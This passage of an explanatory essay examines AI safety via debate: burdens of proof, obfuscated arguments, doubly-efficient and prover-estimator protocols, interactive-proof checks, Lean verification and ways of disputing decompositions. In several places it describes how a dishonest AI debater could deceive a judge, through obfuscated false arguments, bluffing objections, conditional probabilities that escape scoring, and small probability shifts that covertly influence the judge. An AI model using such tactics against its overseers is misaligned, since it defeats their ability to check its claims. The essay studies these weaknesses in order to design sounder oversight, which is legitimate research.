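Waiting often favours one side too. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* models debates over several issues in which people argue for and against each option. In the model, some arguments against both the status quo and a comprehensive reform still decide the debate in favour of the status quo. If a draw leaves the present policy in place, a debater who wants to keep that policy doesn't need to win. For example, if a drug is already on sale and the debate about whether it is harmful ends in a draw, people will keep taking it.

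### Having evidence and producing it

Lawyers distinguish two burdens that the classic debate game treats as one. The burden of production determines how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. The burden of persuasion determines how strong the evidence must be to win. In the classic game, an objector meets both burdens by producing a false leaf. If it can't produce one, it loses, whatever other evidence it has.

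The judge could decide in two stages. An objector would first have to produce some evidence against the claim, such as a failed primality test, but would not have to identify a false step. The proposer would then have to answer that evidence, and the judge would weigh the evidence against the answer. An objector that merely insisted there was a flaw somewhere would lose at the first stage, but so would an honest expert whose only evidence was long experience.

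That expert's difficulty fits a distinction the philosophers Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster draw in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* between the requirement to have enough evidence for a view and the requirement to provide it to others. An honest objector who can't locate the flaw may meet only the first requirement, while a bluffing objector meets neither.

Some philosophers think that requiring more evidence from one side than the other can help people find the truth, because time for argument is limited. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, it is usually more efficient to ask a doubter for reasons than to make the speaker prove it. But this only determines who should speak next. A judge also needs enough evidence to accept a claim, and an objector's failure to give reasons may not provide any.

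Treating the objector's failure to find a flaw as proof would be an argument from ignorance, which infers that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Philosophers often call this a fallacy, but courts use something like it when they acquit a defendant because the prosecution has not proved its case. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses the view that this is legitimate in law because a court has to decide under uncertainty and everyone knows the standards of proof in advance. An acquittal decides what happens to the defendant without establishing innocence. Similarly, a default verdict can be a reasonable way to end a debate, but it is evidence about the claim only if the objector would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

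In an economic model by Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), two equally informed advocates pay to keep giving information to a voter. In their application to court proceedings, the best burden of proof favours the advocate whose information costs more. For the factoring argument, this suggests favouring the objector, since dividing a range into intervals is easy and finding the one with the false claim is practically impossible. But for a long sound argument, the proposer may be unable to prove every step, and the judge doesn't know which kind of argument it is.

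In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) counted the mistakes that different rules produce in a small example. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five equally important considerations each favour one outcome or the other, and the right outcome is the one that at least three favour. Both debaters know all five, and neither can present false evidence. The listener has time to hear only two arguments.

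Five considerations, each favouring one debater or the other, can combine in 32 ways. If one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two considerations in its favour, the listener gets ten combinations wrong. A better rule sorts the considerations beforehand into a group of three and a group of two, and requires the two presented to come from the same group. The listener then gets four wrong, the fewest possible with one speaker. The minimum is five if both debaters speak at once, and three if one replies to the other.

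Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that produces no mistakes. One debater lists three considerations it says are in its favour, and loses only if the opponent proves that one of them isn't. The debater's claim is therefore accepted by default, and the objector bears the burden of proof. The rule works because the opponent knows all five considerations and can always disprove a false claim about them.

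The result changes if the opponent sometimes can't expose a false list. In 16 of the 32 combinations, the debater making the list is on the wrong side and has to include at least one false consideration. If the opponent exposes a false list with probability s, the listener makes 16(1 − s) mistakes on average. The listener makes four mistakes under the best rule for one speaker, which doesn't depend on the opponent. So putting the burden on the objector leads to fewer mistakes only if s is above 75%. With an obfuscated argument, s is close to zero.

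### Rewarding a debater and approving an action

A verdict can serve as a reward in training, or it can decide whether people act on a claim. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses debate for both. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline datacentre. The agent works for 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and then sends out a research paper. Debates assess its actions along the way, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. A separately trained version of the model then debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

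In training, a single mistaken verdict usually does little harm. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out but worry about systematic ones. Accepting obfuscated arguments is a systematic error because it repeatedly rewards the same dishonest technique. Developers choosing a reward therefore need to think mainly about what the debaters will learn, but when deciding whether to approve an action, they need to consider how likely this particular claim is to be false and how much damage acting on it would then do.

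Accepting unresolved claims by default gives objectors a strong reason to search for flaws. This is useful in training, but it would be a reckless way to approve dangerous actions. Developers could use a different default for each purpose, refusing to act on an unresolved claim but rewarding its proposer in training as if the debate were a draw.

The two can't always be kept apart. If a system earns rewards for getting its plans approved, each refusal also affects what it proposes next. Kaplow discusses similar cases in law. A company may not look for a merger partner if it expects regulators to block the merger. In such cases he would add these effects on behaviour to the direct benefits and harms of permitting or forbidding the act.

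Requiring a paper to pass several debates can screen out some false papers, but it doesn't protect against obfuscation. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate. If the debates are independent, it has only a 0.8% chance of passing three in a row. But a false paper whose flaw no objector can find will pass however many debates the developers hold. Adding debates also causes more false refusals, since a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has only a 60% chance of passing ten.

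Buhl and colleagues have in mind a protocol meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. It gives no answer when small errors in the estimates for the subclaims could change the conclusion. They consider this safe, but warn that the protocol won't be very useful if many important questions are like this. A claim can be true even if its support is fragile. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim stands if most of the papers in a field support it, and 50 out of 99 do, so a single mistaken paper would overturn the result.

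Giving no answer is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In the research setting, the developers can discard the paper and try again. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings like this, where it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm. If a single false acceptance could do 999 times as much harm as a false refusal, the judge would have to be more than 99.9% sure of a claim before accepting it. Retraining the system afterwards would not undo the damage.

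## When is it safe to accept a claim that no one has refuted?

A judge can safely accept an unrefuted claim if an honest objector would have found any flaw serious enough to make the claim false. In the earlier formula, s, the chance that the objector finds and shows the flaw, must be close to 1. The factoring debate fails this test because the argument is too large for anyone to search. Developers could make the proposer write everything down so that the objector can go through it step by step, or they could stop relying on the objector and accept a claim only when it passes enough checks.

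### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the first approach in their 2023 protocols, which they call doubly-efficient debate because the honest debaters can work efficiently and the judge needs even less computation. In the simplest version, everyone has agreed on a procedure for answering the question, and each step is either a simple calculation or something a person can judge.

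1. The proposer carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. The objector names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier results that the step depends on.
3. The judge checks that step against those results. If the step is wrong, the objector wins. Otherwise the proposer wins.

The objector finds an error by carrying out the procedure and comparing its results with the proposer's. At the first step where they differ, everything that step depends on still matches, so the proposer's result there must be wrong. This takes about as much work as answering the question once. An honest debater therefore always wins when proposing a true claim or objecting to a false one, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

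People don't always judge the same thing the same way, so a second version treats their judgments as probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn tells the proposer to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and run the statistics. For each study, the proposer states the probability that a person would call it flawed, and the debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. The objector can stop the debate at any step. If it stops at a study to which the proposer gave a probability of 3/4, human raters judge that study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4. If the objector never stops the debate, the written result stands.

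An honest objector in this protocol lets an error pass only if it is too small to matter, meaning that similar errors at every step would change the final probability of a "yes" by less than one percentage point. How small that is depends on a number K, which measures how strongly the result depends on the individual judgements. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by up to 1 percentage point on every judgement, the final probability shifts by at most K points.

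The guarantee is weaker than in the simple version. A true claim with an honest proposer wins at least 60% of the time, and a false claim facing an honest objector wins at most 40% of the time. Holding the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the first figure to about 98%. For a fixed K, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. With K equal to 1, the judge in the published proof collects about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a more careful proof might reduce that number. If K is as large as the square root of the number of steps, debate no longer reduces the number of human judgements needed.

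Ignoring small errors also lets the proposer shift each probability slightly without giving the objector grounds to stop, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. These shifts can convey information about something the judge never asked about, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even if the verdict is correct, the proposer may have influenced the judge's other beliefs. Holland and colleagues suggest that the objector also look for errors that persist over many rounds.

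### Questioning separate copies

Both versions use cross-examination, which means questioning several copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Developers can create these copies by running the same model several times, or by removing the earlier messages from its input. Otherwise, a proposer could change its account of earlier steps to make the disputed step look right, whereas a copy that hasn't been shown the dispute has no information about which answers to change.

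Cross-examination also saves the judge a lot of reading. Without it, the debaters have to keep halving the procedure, as in the prime-counting debate, and each time the proposer states what its complete working notes would contain at the midpoint. A million-step procedure takes about 20 rounds, and the judge has to check the notes from each round, which comes to 20,000 pages if each set of notes runs to 1,000. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the disputed step and whatever it depends on.

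When the debaters draw an answer at random, neither of them can fix the result. Each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen the other number. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 1.3, which becomes 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 3/4, they record the study as flawed. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. This prevents the trick described earlier, in which a dishonest proposer chose the noise in the noisy simulation.

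### Arguments that nobody can write out

In the earlier example, recursion cut the number of written steps from a million to 2,000, and writing everything out gives up that reduction. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factor up to its square root, a proposer would have to cover roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. It could never finish, so this false claim would fail, but so would a true claim whose only argument was that long. The objector bears the burden of proof only when the proposer can write out the whole argument; otherwise the proposer bears it.

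Computer scientists call the class of problems that this method can handle MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a proposed solution, and Arthur checks it in a realistic amount of time, making some random choices. If the right answer is "yes", some solution passes Arthur's check more than two-thirds of the time, and if it is "no", every solution passes less than one-third of the time. In debate, the check also includes human judgements, possibly far more than anyone would have time to make, but the debate reduces them to judgements about a single step.

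People don't need to know how to answer the question themselves. A researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and the proposer could supply its own plan with a justification for each part. But people must be able to check that plan step by step, given enough time. An advanced system might reach an answer by a feasible computation that leaves no record people could check, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to deal with longer arguments. In it, the objector states probabilities instead of naming a false step.

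Even this limited method could settle many more claims. In the example of 1,000 claims, 200 true ones had arguments too long for the judge to check. Suppose AI systems could write out and recheck 120 of those arguments. The judge could then refuse every claim that lacks a written argument and miss only 80 true ones. With a competent, honest objector, the judge would accept no false claims.

That objector must predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too much to expect. The judge must also be right about the disputed step. In slides about the work, they warn that debaters might exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. If the judge shares such an error, an objector gains nothing by pointing it out.

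### How little the judge has to read

A judge doesn't even have to work out who won. The judge's method for reaching a verdict is itself a computation, so the proposer can write that out too, and the objector can point to a mistake in it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to extend their formula for how much the judge must read, log₂(size) + 3 bits, to any debate that a circuit could decide.

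A judge needs to read about 20 bits to settle a debate over a question a million bits long. This is the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates, so with fewer than 20 bits some parts of the question could never affect the verdict. Harder debates can require more. If deciding the debate took a circuit of a trillion gates, the estimate would be 43 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps, since a judge who accepts being wrong a third of the time still needs at least 17.

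Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether debaters with realistic limits on their computing power could keep the amount the judge must read so small. Even if they could, that wouldn't make an unrefuted claim any safer to accept. If the objector reports no error, the judge has seen almost none of the argument and depends entirely on the objector's search.

### Accepting a claim only when it passes checks

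Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the objector. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. Their method builds on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers a weaker verifier's questions. The proposer carries the whole burden of proof, and the judge rejects the claim if any check fails.

Suppose answering a question takes a million human judgements, and the result would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. The proposer works out what all the judgements would be, records them, and sends the judge a short code computed from the record, so that it can't change the record later without being caught. It then proves cryptographically that the recorded judgements lead to the claimed result. The judge picks 200 of them at random and checks whether people would really make them. If more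 than 1% of the recorded judgements are wrong, all 200 checks will pass at most 13.5% of the time. With 600 checks, that limit falls to about 0.2%. This version assumes the proposer can't break the cryptography, but Chen and colleagues also give a slower one that works against a proposer with unlimited computing power.

The method works only if a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result. They could in the earlier example of 50 supporting papers out of 99, so the judge would have to check every paper. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for all computations, for much the same reason. An objector is most useful in such cases because it can point to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues study debates in which so much depends on each step. If the objector can't find the wrong answer, as in the factoring debate, neither this method nor an objector helps.

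Chen and colleagues suggest making results less fragile by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They have not yet worked out which tasks this would suit, or tested the method on real tasks. The judge also needs a description of the procedure the proposer is supposed to follow, so the method doesn't yet cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

In another method for fragile results, the judge checks only one answer. This method requires the answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so a false record almost always fails at a random point. But that point usually doesn't correspond to a real question, so someone could calculate the answer there from a database but couldn't get it by asking a person.

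All of this assumes that the judge makes no mistakes when checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human error. In their protocol, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim, and each passed check adds to the evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a set level, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. To apply the protocol, someone has to justify three figures:

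- the chance that a false claim passes a check, whatever the model answers;
- the chance that the person carries out a check correctly;
- the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

For example, suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for human error. Each pass then doubles the evidence, which starts at 1. To keep false acceptances below 5%, the person accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 20, which takes five passes. As with repeated debates, each extra check also makes it more likely that a true claim is refused, in this case because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake.

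Several weak checks can be better than one exact check. In one of the paper's examples, a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, and a person checks the result. Redoing the multiplication correctly would expose any error, but the person slips about 6% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product about 6% of the time. With the same effort, they could do five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time if done correctly. They would then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for human reliability rather than measuring them.

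Random checks work poorly when the flaw shows up in only one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. If the person picks requirements at random and checks each correctly 90% of the time, keeping false acceptances below 5% takes 332 passed checks. Checking all 100 requirements twice takes only 200 checks and would miss the broken requirement 1% of the time.

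Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model replaced the person. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

| Test | Model answering | Model checking | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
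| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, which shows that an answer can survive questioning without being any more likely to be true. These results don't test the protocol's guarantee, because the checking models chose their own questions and ran no checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

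### Letting a computer check every step

Debate and random checks both save human effort by leaving most of an argument unread. In mathematics, a computer can often check every step instead. Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code in Lean, a programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each proof establishes its theorem, so nobody has to search for flaws, however well hidden they might be.

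OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof from September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can by showing that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In the proof, large terms in the equations have to cancel precisely, so an error in one of them could ruin the result. Checking a random sample of steps would therefore give little evidence of whether the proof was sound. AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

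The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Checkers also need to look at what a proof assumes, because Lean lets users add their own axioms, so a proof could assume its conclusion. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) used a second kernel and a tool that checks for axioms outside a permitted list.

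### What a formal proof leaves open

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a certain number is prime but mistypes a digit. If the mistyped number is prime, the kernel will accept a correct proof that it is, even if the original number is composite. A mistake in a definition is harder to spot. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult theorem in computer science. People then checked the final statement and every definition it depends on for conclusions that were too weak or conditions that didn't belong.

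A verified proof can also differ from the accompanying written explanation. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a smaller mismatch in their own work. They checked their main theorem about doubly-efficient debate in Lean, but the random numbers in that version come from an outside source instead of the debaters.

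People can dispute what a formal statement means. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the million or so lines of Lean matched the problem and were satisfied that they did, though they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics website, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly rules out as a solution. Experts can settle this by comparing one formal statement with a few pages of text, without having to find an error in a million lines of code.

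## Can the objector reject the way a claim is broken down?

In a debate, every subclaim can be true even though together they don't establish the claim. Under the classic rule the objector then loses, because it has to pick a false subclaim and there isn't one. To win, it would have to dispute the decomposition itself. It could say that the subclaims don't imply the claim, that the proposer couldn't know the answers it has given, or that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, an objection that Li and colleagues build their protocol around. But a bluffing objector can say these things about any true claim.

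### True subclaims, false conclusion

Barnes and colleagues give a small example in their write-up of the 2019 debates. The proposer claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". Suppose it also says that there are three primes up to 5, which brings the total to five. If "between" includes 5, both subclaims are true, but the proposer has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the subclaim about "between 5 and 10" is false because only 7 lies in that range. The objector asks a separate copy of the proposer what "between" means, and then knows whether to attack that subclaim or the step from the subclaims to the conclusion.

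The physics debates produced a harder case. The dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone, or by the ice and the trapped air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but the total needn't increase, so nothing has to spill. An increase in the combined displacement would make the water spill, but no such increase happens. A debater who can switch between the two meanings can defend every step separately. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often worked by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually true.

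Their early 2020 rules therefore allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument. An argument had two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and each debater had another 250 characters for objections. The opponent could concede an objection or challenge it. If the opponent challenged it, the next round could be about whether the objection was right, and the winner of that round won the whole debate.

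By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had made this objection part of the decomposition. Every round included an extra question about which answer is better, given the round's other questions and answers. An objector who thinks the subclaims are true but misleading picks the extra question, and the debate continues from there. If the claim is false, either a subclaim is false or the proposer has answered the extra question wrongly, so the objector always has something to pick.

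This doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. Nobody in the factoring debate disputes that a number is prime if none of the intervals contains a factor. In the formal-logic example, "A implies F" was already one of the subclaims, and the objector couldn't tell whether it was the false one.

Li and colleagues use a rule, rather than the debaters' judgment, to decide whether a decomposition is acceptable. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining the answers to the subclaims, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true". The rule can also reject a decomposition. For any decomposition it accepts, people must be able to check easily that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim. The rule may reject a correct decomposition because it is hard to verify, but Li and colleagues think it would still be useful if it accepted most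 of the obviously valid ones. The burden of proof on this point therefore falls on the proposer. Some true claims will fail, but a bluffing objector gains nothing by disputing that the subclaims imply the claim, since its opinion doesn't count.

### Doubts that depend on each other

An objector who can't locate a flaw has trouble stating its view one subclaim at a time. Suppose the proposer's subclaims are A and B, and the objector is sure that exactly one of them is false but has no idea which. If it gives each a 50% chance of being true, it seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true, and therefore that the claim is true, even though it is certain the claim is false.

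Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by having debaters answer each of the proposer's questions assuming the proposer's earlier answers are right. The objector can then say that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The chance that both are true is then 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is what the objector believes.

The same approach works for a longer list. If a factor is equally likely to be in any of four intervals, the objector gives the proposer's "no factor" answers probabilities of 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. The last probability is 0 because, if the first three intervals contain no factor, the fourth must contain one.

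But the judge can't confirm this by looking in the fourth interval. Three times out of four, the factor is in one of the other intervals and the judge finds nothing. The objector hasn't made a mistake in those cases, since its 0% applied only if the first three intervals were empty. The judge would have to search those three to find out whether they were, and nobody can do that for a large number. A bluffing objector can give the same four figures for a prime number, and the judge would again find nothing in the fourth interval.

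This also gives bluffers a way around the scoring. Barnes and Christiano scored probabilities instead of only counting wins, to discourage exaggeration. Suppose a step is 98% likely to be true. If only wins counted, a debater who says 99.99% would beat one who says 98% in 98% of debates. Under a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 on the other debater when the step is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. Giving a true subclaim a probability of 0% would bring an unlimited penalty. But if the 0% is conditional on earlier subclaims being true, it brings no penalty unless the judge can also establish those subclaims.

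### Could the proposer know the answers?

The factoring argument has another flaw, which is that the proposer claims each interval contains no factor but has no way to know this. The planted problems described earlier, from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, turn this flaw into an objection that the judge can check.

The post's model has two sources of answers, which computer scientists call oracles. One represents human judgement, and the other represents whatever the debaters can work out with the methods they have learned. Each can return "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others.

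Asked about the intervals for a large composite number, the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know" every time. An honest proposer would have to write that down, and its argument would collapse. The dishonest proposer writes "no factor" 1,024 times. Only one of those answers is false, but all 1,024 of them claim knowledge that the proposer doesn't have. The objector can't find the false answer, but it may be able to show that the proposer is pretending to know. The proposed rules are as follows:

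1. The proposer writes out its argument, with an answer to each subclaim.
2. The objector either names a step that it says is wrong, as in the classic game, or makes up a similar problem whose solution it already knows.
3. If it makes up a problem, it gives it to a separate copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate.
4. If the copy gives an answer, the objector may continue the debate about that problem instead. If the copy says it doesn't know, the objector has to go back and name a step in the original argument.
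5. The debate continues down to a single step, which the judge checks.

In the factoring debate, the planted problem is the product of two large primes. If the copy answers, as the proposer did, that none of 1,024 intervals contains a factor, the objector names the interval containing the smaller prime, and the judge confirms it with one division. If the copy guesses an interval, it is right about once in 1,024 tries. Asking about one random interval would be a much weaker test, because "no factor" would nearly always be correct.

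A reader of the post asked why the copy wouldn't just say that it doesn't know. The rules allow this answer, and the proposer loses nothing when the copy gives it. The reply was that the judge would need some reason to think the two problems were about equally hard, so that repeated answers of "I don't know" to one kind would count as evidence about the other. The researchers didn't know how to define this similarity usefully, so they couldn't make the protocol work. They already had a different protocol in mind.

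Making the proposer lose whenever its copy can't answer would let a bluffing objector defeat a true claim. Suppose the disputed number is prime. The proposer can use a primality test to establish that every interval is empty, but its copy still can't factor the objector's test number, which the objector can make with one multiplication. A fair test would have used another prime. If the disputed number is composite, though, a prime is the wrong test, because the copy would pass it easily. So the choice of a related problem depends on whether the disputed number is prime, which is what the debate is about.

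### What counts as a related problem

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* requires that the objector can plant solutions and that the copy cannot tell the planted problems from those in real debates. A copy that recognised the tests could admit ignorance in them, while the proposer kept pretending to know the answers in real debates.

A factoring test can easily be harder or easier than the disputed problem. If an objector multiplies 83 by 97, the result is 8,051, which equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Anyone who checks whether the number is just below a square will find the factors at once. This shortcut works because the two primes are close together, so a copy that passes the test hasn't shown that it could factor a number whose prime factors are far apart. A bluffing objector would deliberately make the test too hard by choosing numbers much larger than the disputed one.

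Even a fair test shows only that the proposer can solve problems of this kind. The proposer might pass every test and then lie about the disputed problem. This is less worrying if the objector is equally capable, because the objector could solve that problem too and name the false subclaim. If the proposer passes the tests, an objector's failure to name a false subclaim is therefore stronger evidence that there isn't one. This reasoning doesn't hold when the disputed problem is unusually hard for its kind, because both debaters could pass every test and still be unable to find the flaw.

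For some problems, nobody can build an example around a known solution. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a scrambled code, and there is no known quick way to find a text that produces a given code. Suppose the subclaims are about whether some addition to a text would give it one fixed code. The objector can't prepare a solved example without finding such an addition, which is the hard problem itself. If each question instead specifies its own code, the objector can easily prepare an example by choosing an addition, calculating the resulting code, and asking the copy for an addition that produces it.

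The post also considers a general recipe in which the objector takes a question and a random candidate solution. If the candidate works, the objector keeps the question. If it fails, the objector reverses the question so that the candidate works. Suppose the question is whether a network has a route of at most ten steps between two points, and the candidate takes fifteen. The reversed question asks for a route of more than ten steps that never visits the same point twice. Short routes are easy to find, but finding long ones of this kind is intractable in general. A proposer who could honestly answer every original question would therefore fail many of the reversed ones.

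Planted problems may be unnecessary when extra effort gradually improves an answer, as in a search for the best option. One reply below the post suggests giving each side more computing power in turn and seeing whether the answer changes. Factoring doesn't allow this gradual improvement, because a search reveals nothing about where a factor is until it is close to finding one.

### Making objections cost something

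A bluffing objector could say "these subclaims don't settle it" or "you can't know that" in every debate. The bluff soon fails if the judge can check the objection, for example by seeing whether two ranges overlap or whether 83 times 97 is 8,051. If the judge can't check it, the proposer has to defend its decomposition with another set of subclaims, and the objector can repeat the objection to each new set until the debate reaches its depth limit.

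Under the early 2020 rules, if a debate ended with every objection conceded, the judge was to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded and that there were no other obvious ones. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this inference was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. Suppose the honest debater would win 85% of the time in a round about the objection, but 88% of the time if it conceded the point and moved on. It should concede, and the judge would then treat the concession as a sign that the objection was right, although it is probably wrong.

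Debaters could also keep a debate going indefinitely. If the rules chose one of them at random to decide where the debate went next, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever its turn came, and the judge would never reach anything small enough to check. Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments to stop this:

1. The debaters give their answers for the round.
2. Each says whether it is willing to give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next.
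3. If neither is willing, the debate ends there.
4. If one is willing, it pays and chooses.
5. If both are willing, the rules select one of them at random.

They don't specify the penalty, but suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice loses 0.02. An objector who knows of a false leaf ten divisions down loses 0.2 points reaching it and gains 1. A debater who keeps returning to the same question loses 1 point, the value of a win, after 50 rounds without gaining anything.

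The payments also discourage an honest objector who can't locate the flaw. If it guesses between two halves at each of ten divisions, it pays 0.2 for one chance in 1,024 of finding the false leaf. It would need a 20% chance to break even, so it would have to pick the right half about 85% of the time. An expert with good hunches might manage that. Anyone else should stop paying. If the proposer doesn't pay either, the judge has two conflicting answers and still needs a default verdict.

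### Defeaters instead of decompositions

All these rules assume that a debate moves down a tree of subclaims. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that debate might work without one. "Factored cognition" is the idea that people can settle hard questions by breaking them into parts they can judge. Demski assumes instead that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would convince the judge the argument is bad. A defeater can itself be a bad argument, and then it has a defeater too.

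In Demski's game, one debater makes a proposal and the two then take turns. The judge evaluates each new contribution assuming nobody will defeat it. A debater scores 1 point for an apparently decisive defeater, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores nothing. In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with $100, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other points out that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second concedes.

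The uneven scores are meant to make conceding better than bluffing. Suppose the opponent can expose any bluff, but the debate ends before it can do so with probability e. If a defeated debater lost only 1 point, a bluff would earn 1 − (1 − e) = e on average, so bluffing would always be worthwhile. With a loss of 2, a bluff earns 1 − 2(1 − e) = 2e − 1, which is negative when e is below 50%.

An objection can defeat an argument without identifying a false step. In the factoring debate, a failed primality test might be enough, and the proposer would then have to find fault with the test. The burden of proof passes to whichever debater has just been answered, and an unanswered argument stands. This is safe only if debaters can find the objections that defeat bad arguments, and they may not be able to when the arguments are obfuscated. One reader added that even if someone can describe a flaw,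 the judge still has to see that the description fits the argument.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the game also requires at least some good arguments to have no defeaters. If every argument has some reply that the judge would find convincing, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no way of scoring the judge's decisions can guarantee honesty. Demski accepted this and hoped instead that misleading replies would be harder to find during training. Demski also gave up most of the case for the uneven scores. An honest debater who fears a misleading reply should speak only if its objection is more than twice as likely to defeat the argument as to be defeated in turn. The first debater could therefore lie, the second could stay silent, and the judge would accept the lie because nobody had answered it.

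Shah preferred a game in which the objector must dispute specific parts of the proposer's argument. Demski answered with an example of what an objector might do without that rule. One debater says that 2 + 2 is 4, because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The other says that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the second debater is asked which of the first debater's steps is wrong, it says that it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows one of them must be. It wants the debate to move to its own argument, where each false sum rests on another false sum and the debate runs out of time before the judge can check any of them.

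Shah suggested that debates could explore both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take about twice the work. An objector could then reject the proposer's way of breaking down a claim without naming a false step, but would have to offer its own argument, ending in something the judge can check. A primality test and its proof might meet that requirement, but the claim that 2 + 2 is 5 would not, and neither would an expert's feeling, after years of similar problems, that something about the proposer's argument is wrong.

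## Can the burden be shifted by asking the objector for probabilities?

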